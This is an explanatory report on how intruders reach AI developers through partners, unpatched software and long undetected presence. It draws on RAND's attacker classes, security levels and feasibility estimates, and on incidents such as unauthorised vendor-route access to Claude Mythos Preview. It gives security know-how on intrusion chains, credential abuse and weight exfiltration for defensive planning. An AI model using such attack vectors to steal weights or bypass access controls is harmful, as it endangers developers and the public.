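# Cyber intrusion threats to AI developers through partners, affiliates and outdated software

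## What intruders want from AI developers, and three ways they get in

Cyber intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, usually to copy, alter or misuse what it holds. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, are attractive targets, and they are exposed through outsiders as well as through their own offices and servers. Cloud companies host their models, contractors prepare their data, evaluators test their unreleased systems, and outside programmers write much of the software their research runs on. A partner is any outside organisation that holds a developer's data or can reach its systems. An affiliate is a subsidiary, acquired company or joint venture whose systems connect to the developer's. An intruder who cannot break into the developer directly may find it easier to get in through a partner or affiliate.

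### What there is to steal

The assets differ in their value to a thief and in how many people must handle them. A developer can lock away something that only a few machines need, but not knowledge that its researchers use every day.

| Asset | What a thief gains | How widely the developer must share it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) | A working copy of the model, free of the developer's monitoring | Narrowly: the systems that store and run the model, often at a cloud host |
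| Algorithmic insights (unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better), including training methods | Better models of the thief's own | Broadly among researchers and engineers, in code, documents, chats and memory |
| Training data | Savings on collecting and cleaning; private records to sell | Research teams and the contractors who collect or label the data |
| Source code | Insights in working form; clues to further weaknesses | Most engineers, and the outside services that store and build code |
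| Credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that grant access) | Whatever the rightful holder can reach | Every employee, every partner with access, and many automated programs |
| Access to unreleased models | Early use of abilities that the public does not have | Evaluators, chosen partners and sometimes their vendors |

Weights are valuable because they contain the result of all the other work. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure that engineers set before training, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token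 is a word or part of one). Those figures are for 2023 models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. It adds that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that restrains its developer.

Few people need to read the whole file of a model's weights, since users need only the model's answers and most engineers need only to run it. RAND therefore judged that developers could protect weights more easily than architecture or training data, by placing them behind interfaces that resist copying. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models with only one partner, Microsoft. Other outsiders got an API, which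 lets programs send requests to a model and receive answers.

Algorithmic insights are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for any new technique or design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences, so one overheard phone call could reveal them. Across language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power required for a given performance about every eight months. Stealing two years of progress at that rate (three halvings) would let a thief reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

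Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which refines a model using people's judgements of its answers. An outsider who learned of it before publication would have gained no usable model, but would have had an advantage in each later generation. The gain depends on having the computers, data and engineers to apply the method, and it shrinks once others discover the same thing. A thief without those resources might still sell the method to someone better equipped.

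Intruders usually gain less from training data, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND noted. Intruders gain more from data that a developer has commissioned or cleaned at its own expense, and from records of customers' conversations.

Access to an unreleased model is the only asset on the list that developers deliberately give to outsiders. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. It still gave access to twelve partner organisations and roughly forty other groups, according to *The Zero-Day Monster*, in the newsletter aicentral. The Week's *AI arms race* reported that Anthropic soon confirmed it was investigating how a group of users had gained unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Those users were able to use the model,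 which is a smaller loss for Anthropic than the theft of its weights would be.

### Espionage and crime for profit

A state-linked group is a set of hackers that a company, investigator or government has judged to work for or with a state. That judgement often relies on indirect evidence, so it matters who made it. Such groups want information that helps their government or its industries, and a theft is worth more to them if the victim never learns of it. Analysts from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), described China's state hacking as an ecosystem that depends on keeping unauthorised access for long periods without detection.

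Criminals want to make money quickly, and AI companies have things that sell easily. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) describes how criminals use stolen keys to AI services to resell access to models at the owner's expense, which security specialists call LLMjacking. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses, suspected a similar motive for its own breach that autumn, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. Criminals also steal computing power. In March 2024 the Russian technology site Ferra.ru reported in *Крупнейшая ИИ-платформа подверглась атаке* that intruders had exploited Ray, a program for AI work whose control panel required no login by default. They mined cryptocurrency on the servers and left remote-control tools behind for later use.

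The two also differ in resources. On RAND's scale of attackers, a criminal syndicate has about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, while a standard operation by a leading state has a hundred specialists, a year and up to $10 million. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Security Priorities* that AI developers face state threats beyond what any one company can handle, though some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to these developers. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections as enough to deter criminals but perhaps not capable state groups (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Reuters could not verify that report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*).

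The gap between lone hackers and state-backed ones may be narrowing. According to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that AI tools now let a single hacker mount attacks that once required state backing.

Criminals and state-linked groups both have reason to attack an AI developer's partners first. A small contractor is unlikely to spend as much on security as a frontier developer, yet its staff may hold working credentials for the developer's systems, and activity under those credentials looks like ordinary work. One vendor may serve several developers, so a single intrusion can give access to more than one of them. Starting with a partner saves criminals effort. It lets a state-linked group that could attack the developer directly keep its rarest tools in reserve and lower the risk of discovery.

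Having many partners also helps the attacker. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has 40 partners with access, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 per cent. An intruder would therefore be inside some partner in most years, however good the developer's own defences. In practice, breaches are not independent, because partners that run the same faulty product tend to be breached together. This makes years with a breach less frequent but considerably worse.

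Going through a partner has drawbacks for attackers. A partner usually has access to only part of what the developer owns, and each additional network gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion. Attackers will probably take a direct route when one is easy. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed credentials and faulty settings.

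### Three routes, often one operation

In partner access, an intruder enters a developer's systems through an outside organisation's legitimate connection, or steals the developer's data from that organisation's own systems. In November 2025 Mixpanel, which supplied OpenAI with usage statistics, discovered that an intruder had copied data including the names and email addresses of people who used OpenAI's API. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reported that OpenAI found no effect outside Mixpanel's systems. OpenAI still warned users that attackers could use the details in later attacks on them.

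Intruders can get in through outdated software when the owner has not installed the maker's fix for a flaw, or when the product is so old that its maker no longer issues fixes. A zero-day, by contrast, is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Publishing a fix effectively reveals the flaw, so an attacker then only has to find a machine that has not been updated.

Long undetected presence is, strictly speaking, a way to stay in a network rather than enter it. The intruder keeps access for months, studies the network and moves from the first compromised system to others (lateral movement). The time from entry to detection is called dwell time. An intruder with only an hour would often get little more than the contents of the first machine.

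Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real campaigns typically chain several attack vectors, or distinct ways of reaching an asset. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, list the intruder's traditional aims in order as gaining access, acquiring higher privileges, moving to other systems, and copying data out, which is called exfiltration. The following case, including all its dates and sizes, is invented for illustration.

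On day 0 an intruder enters a data-labelling contractor's network through its VPN gateway, the device staff use to connect from home. The manufacturer released a fix four months earlier, but the contractor never installed it. Over the next two weeks the intruder searches the contractor's machines and finds the credentials of an employee who uploads finished work to a frontier developer. On day 15 the intruder signs in to the developer's file-sharing system as that employee. The sign-in triggers no alarm because the account and password are genuine.

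For the next four months the intruder does very little that anyone would notice. The intruder reads project documents to learn which team does what, finds an internal test server that has missed its updates, and uses an old flaw in it to gain administrator rights. By day 135 the intruder can reach a research team's shared documents, which take up 50 megabytes, about as much as a dozen photographs, and copies them out the next day. The developer learns of the intrusion on day 200, when the contractor reports its own breach, after a dwell time of 185 days in the developer's network.

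Outdated software helped this intruder twice and partner access helped once, but neither would have yielded much without the months in between. Updating the gateway would have stopped the operation at the start. Limiting the contractor account to its own upload folder would have done the same, at least on the developer's side. A cap on outgoing data would not have protected the documents, but it might have protected the weights, which at 2 terabytes would be 40,000 times larger. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats this volume as a distinctive feature of weight theft, since even an attacker who controls a model server must still move a significant amount of data out of the data centre.

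### Known thefts and leaks

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed by the victims, and the finding does not cover leaks. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in March 2023 and Mistral in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues also mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

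Fireworks AI listed model weights among the compromised data in its statement of 9 November 2026, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, links partly built models to an earlier breach in October. Fireworks gives its customers access to open models, so the files were probably versions that customers had adapted. The reports give no sign that a frontier developer lost the weights of a closed model.

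Recruited insiders are a different problem, and so is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers collected through the public interface. Qubit reports that Anthropic accused actors linked to Alibaba of doing this in 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026.

Thefts of algorithmic insights are even harder to count. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in July 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The intruder took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023. They did not tell the public, since the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, since they believed the intruder was a private individual without ties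 to a foreign government. Outsiders learned of the theft only through the press, about fifteen months after OpenAI's employees did, so the absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has occurred.

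## Deciding which attackers to defend against

No developer can keep out every possible intruder and still run its models for paying customers, so each has to decide which attackers to plan for. The public record of past thefts is too thin to settle that decision. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024, gives developers a common scale. It groups attackers into five classes by their resources, estimates how likely each class is to succeed by each method, and describes a level of defence to match each class. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights kept the same five classes.

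### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacities and numbers OC1 to OC5. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers in the class with the same number.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Aim of the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; mass attacks with no particular target | SL1: likely to stop them |
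| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely to stop most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely to stop them |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely to stop most |
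| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

The resources behind an attack determine its class, and the typical attackers are only examples. A famous criminal group that sends the same crude attack to thousands of companies is an OC2 threat to each of them. States have advantages that money alone does not buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. According to RAND, the most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a developer can face one without being a government's top priority.

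Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a disgruntled researcher has much less money and skill than a crime syndicate but starts with access that the syndicate would have to steal. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

### The attack vectors and their chances of success

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for governments, and six were prominent in the security industry. The others were specialists in insider threats and independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers.

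RAND used these interviews and published sources to list 38 attack vectors for stealing weights. It included most of them because someone had used them successfully against a real system. It also included a few without a public example, either because several experts said such attacks had happened or because most of those who commented expected them soon.

The vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them, for example by finding a second, less protected copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining four are eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical entry, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribing employees and planting job candidates. One weakness is usually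 enough to compromise a developer, so strong protection against hacking does not make up for an unguarded server room.

The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. Each score, from 1 to 5, stands for a range of probabilities. The table gives the ranges for the vectors closest to partner access, outdated software and long undetected presence.

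| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that already has a patch | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| A reported flaw without a full patch | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
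| Widening access already gained | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Services and equipment the developer uses | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Outside code built into the developer's own | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Vendors with access to information | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
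| A ready supply of zero-days | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

Each figure is the chance that a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defences completes a step that directly helps the attacker obtain the weights. The chance of stealing the model is a separate matter. The estimate accounts for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of trying.

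Repeated attempts raise the odds, just as having many partners does, so a developer that attracts many weak attackers cannot ignore a low score.

The first row is the strongest argument for routine updating. An amateur with $1,000 has roughly an even chance of succeeding against a company that has left a known flaw unpatched, and the experts thought only exposed credentials and social engineering were as easy for attackers of that class to exploit. Supply-chain attacks are beyond most amateurs but within reach of organised criminals. Supplier security could therefore be a secondary concern for a developer defending only against lone hackers, but not for one planning for OC3 attackers.

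Vendors that hold information score lower than services and equipment for every class above OC1. RAND does not explain the gap, but its definition of success is probably part of the reason, because few vendors hold anything that leads directly to the weights. The scores might be different for a thief who wanted customer records or research notes.

The experts agreed closely on conventional hacking but much less on supply chains, physical entry and human intelligence. Readers can therefore be more confident in the figures for patched flaws and exposed credentials than in those for partners.

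### What the security levels require

RAND used the scores to assign defences to levels. It placed each defence against a given vector in the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20 per cent chance of using that vector. It then adjusted the results with its experts, because defences interact and any of them may fail.

| Level | What it asks for where partners and software are concerned | Other typical requirements |
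|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Check the reputation of software before using it; install updates fairly often | A second proof of identity besides the password; access only to what each job needs |
| SL2 | Review the security of vendors and suppliers; update often | Keep weights only on servers, in a limited number of monitored places; commission outside reviews |
| SL3 | Hold the supply chain to the developer's own standard; keep an inventory of software; update very often | Let staff use the weights only through interfaces that hinder copying; two independent layers of security |
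| SL4 | Allow only approved software with a verified origin; audit and validate hardware | Limit output from weight storage in hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Use software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Keep stored weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative. SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of good practice applied everywhere. At SL3, a developer has to assume that some attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee or through a zero-day. It therefore reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights and ensures that no single failure exposes them.

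SL4 requires hardware changes. RAND reasons that a state may hold many zero-days at once, so a developer can no longer rely on software at the most critical points. Eight of the 38 vectors first become feasible at OC4, having scored the minimum for every lower class. They include planting a job candidate and gaining influence over the developer through an investment, and a company used to fending off criminals may have no defence against either.

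SL5 was not achievable when RAND wrote in 2024, because it required equipment that nobody had yet developed, and probably help from national security agencies.

RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a certification standard. It advises developers to implement one level properly before spending heavily on the next. A company that must move up several levels within a few years should still start early on the measures that take longest.

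### Why algorithmic insights need different protection

Many of these measures work by confining one large file to a few closely watched machines. They do much less to protect algorithmic insights, which researchers share every day.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the framework to this problem in July 2026. They identified 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for defending against the same five classes of attacker. The new levels add to the old ones. A developer first needs suitable protection for its models, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to build them. It can then choose different levels for weights and insights. For example, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target, it can choose the fourth level for weights and only the second for insights.

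The two studies differ most on attacks that exploit people. RAND's experts gave amateurs and lone professionals at most a 20 per cent chance of stealing weights through bribery. In the study of insights, participants rated human intelligence and the exploitation of other failings of staff and procedure as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including OC1. An employee can give away a method by accident in casual conversation or a conference talk.

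The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that each person can reach only a part. Suppose a developer has ten valuable methods and 300 researchers. If every researcher can open every document, one stolen account exposes all ten methods, and a thief who wants a particular method has 300 accounts to try. If the developer divides the researchers into ten groups of 30 with one method each, a stolen account exposes only one method, and only 30 accounts give access to each method. The drawback is that researchers find it harder to combine ideas across groups, which is how many improvements arise.

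Compartments become stricter from ISL2 upwards. ISL3 adds formal data classification, insider-threat programmes, network separation and supplier checks. ISL4 and ISL5 may require shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to hurt productivity more than the equivalent protection for weights, because they restrict everyday conversation as well as server access. A contractor with no path to the weights may therefore still need strict controls if it joins research meetings or hosts research documents.

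### Which attackers developers promise to stop

Anthropic groups its protections into tiers called AI Safety Levels. ASL-3, the higher of the two in use in early 2026, covers models that could meaningfully help someone cause serious harm. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic says it aims to protect those models' weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists (hackers with a political cause), corporate spies and insiders with little access.

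It excludes three kinds of attacker:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with new combinations of techniques or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks around zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders with persistent access, or the ability to request temporary access, to systems that process model weights

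Anthropic says that defending against sophisticated insiders and such state attackers would take more investment in security than it has so far achieved.

ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but it covers fewer types of attacker. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and RAND gives the example of a senior member of the research team. Anthropic would very likely class such a person as a sophisticated insider, which ASL-3 excludes. RAND points out that measures against insiders work equally well against intruders who pose as employees or take over their devices, so a developer that does less to stop insiders will also be more vulnerable to these intruders.

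Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels (SLs) to state its aims. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The attackers Google DeepMind aimed to stop therefore depended on the model, and the SL2 target did not include organised crime or states. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 mainly described kinds of control, such as restricted access and layered defences. Outsiders can learn more from it about which controls the company should install than about which attackers it should be able to stop.

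Outsiders have more need of a clear list of attackers when a company stops specifying its controls. Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policies listed required controls for each tier, but the company dropped those lists from the third version because it found them too rigid. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. If the company names the classes of attacker it defends against, outsiders can still ask whether one of them could get in.

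### Whether a cloud host's staff are insiders

That question is hard to answer if people disagree about who belongs to a class of attackers. In November 2025 Habryka, a critic writing on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which then promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models ran in many ordinary data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights without much difficulty.

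Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic had promised to withstand a class of attacker without limiting the promise to attackers with a strong motive.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including cloud hosts, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a May 2025 policy update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

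The dispute then moved to who counts as an "insider". Habryka and the people he consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. A second Anthropic employee favoured a broader reading that included people at partner companies, citing guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the commitment, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights, and said he had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with such access. He did not know why the policy referred instead to access to systems that process weights.

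Those two phrases describe different groups. A technician who maintains a server has access to a system that processes weights but no permission to read them. The employee understood that the technician was in scope after all. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' controls. This claim is stronger than the first defence, that the policy excluded the whole scenario.

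Another participant gave technical grounds for the stronger claim. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. He also cited Anthropic's own paper on what data centres would need to withstand physical attack, and said most of those measures were not yet standard practice. NCC Group's review is good evidence that the design would stop a single dishonest technician, but weaker evidence that it would stop a host whose management had ordered the theft, since management could alter equipment and falsify access records.

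The employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. The February 2026 report repeats the phrase about systems that process model weights and does not say whether a partner's employees can count as insiders. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by stating, for each partner, which roles it counts as insiders and whether it claims to be protected against them.

### A worked example with two cloud hosts

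This example and its numbers are illustrative. A developer keeps its weights with two cloud hosts. Host A runs the current model for the public from twelve data centres. Host B trains new models at one site and keeps a spare copy of the current model there. The developer must choose between SL3 and SL4, and the choice determines which outsiders it must examine.

| Partner or system | At SL3 | At SL4 |
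|---|---|---|
| Servers that store or run the model, at both hosts | Inside: dedicated storage devices, restricted interfaces, continuous monitoring | Inside: also hardware limits on output, and encryption of weights while in use |
| Host staff who maintain those servers | Inside, as possible insiders: guarded or locked sites, regular sweeps for unauthorised devices | Inside: every entry logged, no personal devices near the machines |
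| A vendor whose monitoring software runs on the servers | Inside: its security must match the developer's | Inside: its software also needs individual approval and a verified build process |
| Makers of the devices used to reach the weights | Partly inside: the developer buys with security in mind | Inside: auditors check the device's built-in code before use |
| A new investor seeking a collaboration | Outside | Inside: vetted for influence that a state could use |
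| A labelling contractor with its own upload folder | Outside, if the folder has no path to the weights | Outside on the same condition |

RAND extends SL3 to the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. At SL4 the developer also needs each host to alter its equipment. Confidential computing, which encrypts weights while a processor works on them, would address much of the worry about host staff because they could not read the machine's memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the technique but did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024.

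Adding a second host for the weights affects the risk of theft as much as the security level does. For example, if an OC4 operation has a 50 per cent chance of taking the weights from a host at SL3 and a 10 per cent chance at SL4, and can try each host independently, then adding an SL3 host to an SL4 host raises the chance of theft from 10 per cent to 55 per cent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the operation succeeds |
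|---|---|
| Both hosts at SL3 | 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75% |
| Host A at SL4, host B at SL3 | 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 55% |
| Both hosts at SL4 | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% |
| Host A alone, at SL4 | 10% |

Upgrading only host A is poor value, because it means rebuilding twelve data centres to lower the risk by 20 percentage points. An attacker who knows about the spare copy at host B will go straight there. Deleting that copy would cost almost nothing, but host B would still hold weights during training, so the developer would also have to move training to host A or bring host B's single site up to SL4.

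If the developer fears criminals more than states, SL3 at both hosts is a reasonable choice, and it can keep all thirteen sites. If it expects a state to target its next model, it could bring both hosts to SL3 now, start the slow hardware work at host B and three of host A's sites, and keep the new model off the other nine. It would then serve fewer customers at first. The developer has to judge whether the model is valuable enough to justify that loss, because RAND's levels only match defences to attackers.

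### How far to trust the estimates

The feasibility scores are expert judgements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. The published figures are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND overrode expert opinion where evidence contradicted it, so an expert could not rate an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

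The experts largely accepted the requirements for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. A developer that adopts SL4 is therefore relying on a considered compromise between specialists, which is weaker support than a tested result.

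RAND gives reasons to think its estimates are too low for states. Published cases omit most of the best operations, and many of the national security experts said the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on cost can also be too low. A new way into a web browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for very little.

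The scores assume that the victim is an average company at SL1, so a frontier developer with better defences should fare better than the table suggests. It can still use the table to see which vectors are easiest and which attacker class is the first to make each one practical, but the percentages are a poor guide for a developer already at SL3.

The estimates also predate AI systems that carry out intrusions themselves. RAND warned that feasibility could change substantially and marked several vectors as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering and all AI-specific attacks. Beyond the individual scores, the classes themselves rest on the assumption that skilled work requires skilled people. For example, one professional with $10,000 and a few weeks is OC2. If AI agents do the work of nine more specialists, the operation has the labour of OC3 on the budget of OC2. RAND's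 estimates for finding a zero-day and for an attack through a service that the developer uses would then both rise from 20–40 per cent to 60–80 per cent.

Cheap AI labour would not give the same attacker legal cover, the power to intercept communications or a trained agent to place among the job applicants. It should therefore weaken the boundaries between the lower classes of attacker first, and mainly for network attacks. A developer that chose SL2 because only lone hackers seemed interested in attacking it has the most reason to reconsider, starting with its software updates, credentials and suppliers.

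## Limiting what contractors, vendors and affiliates can reach

A developer has little control over how well its partners protect their networks, but it can control which of its systems their accounts can open and how much data it sends them. Those choices largely determine what an intruder gains by breaking into a partner. Reducing access costs little compared with the hardware changes that SL4 requires, since much of the work is cancelling unused permissions.

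### Listing partners and removing access

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every partner and affiliate, including subcontractors.
2. Record what data each one holds and what each of its credentials opens.
3. Remove the data and permissions that current work does not need.
4. Separate the remaining access from other systems, and monitor it.
5. Set an expiry date on every permission, so that it ends unless someone renews it.

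No single department can list every partner with access. Purchasing staff know which companies the developer pays, but they may not know about unpaid research collaborators or free tools that employees have connected to their work accounts. The developer can find more partners by comparing payment records with outside sign-ins, the keys it has issued, and the applications that employees have authorised. Each entry on the list needs a named employee who can explain why the partner still has access.

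Anthropic's human feedback platforms let workers from outside vendors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), and the vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted them. Anthropic later acknowledged that its February 2026 Risk Report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the platforms' filters for blocking help with biological weapons, along with the logging of suspicious exchanges. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

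Vetting alone cannot protect a developer that gives many people access. Suppose one contractor in 10,000 would lend or sell an account. The chance of having at least one such contractor is about 5 per cent among 500 people and more than 99 per cent among 50,000 (1 − 0.9999^50,000). A developer with a large outside workforce should therefore expect some misuse and limit what each account can reach.

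For the second and third steps, the developer compares what each credential permits with what its holder has done in recent months. A contractor who uploads one file a day may have an account that can read the entire file-sharing system. Some rarely used permissions are necessary, such as an auditor's access at the end of the year, so the responsible employee should confirm each removal. The developer also has to ask partners to delete data they no longer need, because cancelling an account doesn't delete the copies they already have.

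### Accounts, logins and keys

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions needed for the current task. It limits what they can do within a system as well as which systems they can reach. A labelling contractor may need to add files to a folder without being able to read what others put there, and a support vendor may need to look up one customer's record without being able to export the whole database.

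Each person also needs a separate account. If 20 people share a login, the developer cannot tell which of them did something, and when one person leaves, it has to change the password for everyone to end that person's access. Sharing also makes intruders harder to notice, because a sign-in at an odd hour or from a new city may come from another member of the group.

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or install malicious software. Codes sent to a phone offer limited protection, since a fake login page can pass both the password and the code to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant login uses a physical security key or a passkey, which is a cryptographic secret stored on a phone or computer. The device checks the site's address before it responds, so a fake page can't collect a response that would work on the real one. Malicious software can still steal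 the token that a site issues after a successful login, which lets the thief skip the login. Short sessions reduce that risk, as does requiring partners to connect only from managed computers.

Programs usually identify themselves with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. The developer can restrict a key so that it works only from the partner's own internet addresses and permits only named models and actions. The address restriction stops someone who finds the key in a leaked file. It does little against an intruder inside the partner's network, but the limits on models and actions still restrict what that intruder can do with the key.

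An expiry date on a credential limits exposure even when the developer does not know that someone has stolen it. If an evaluator needs access for six weeks a year, for example, a key that works only in those weeks would be useless to a thief for the other 46. Automatic expiry also removes permissions that everyone has forgotten.

Separation means putting the systems that partners use in an environment with no direct route to research systems or model weights. All traffic between the two can then pass through one gateway, which is easier to monitor. The most useful alerts are often simple, such as one triggered by a contractor's first request to a model outside their assignment.

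### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Several of these controls are relevant to the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) reports that a group on Discord, a chat service, had been looking for unreleased AI models and guessed Mythos Preview's online address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. It also reports that unauthorised users exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors with access for security testing.

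SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, along with details from a breach at the training-data company Mercor. According to VKTR, the group tried several approaches and got in on the day Anthropic announced the model.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 includes the company's own account of an incident involving the model. The comparison below takes that account from The Next Web. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) gives the same method and times.

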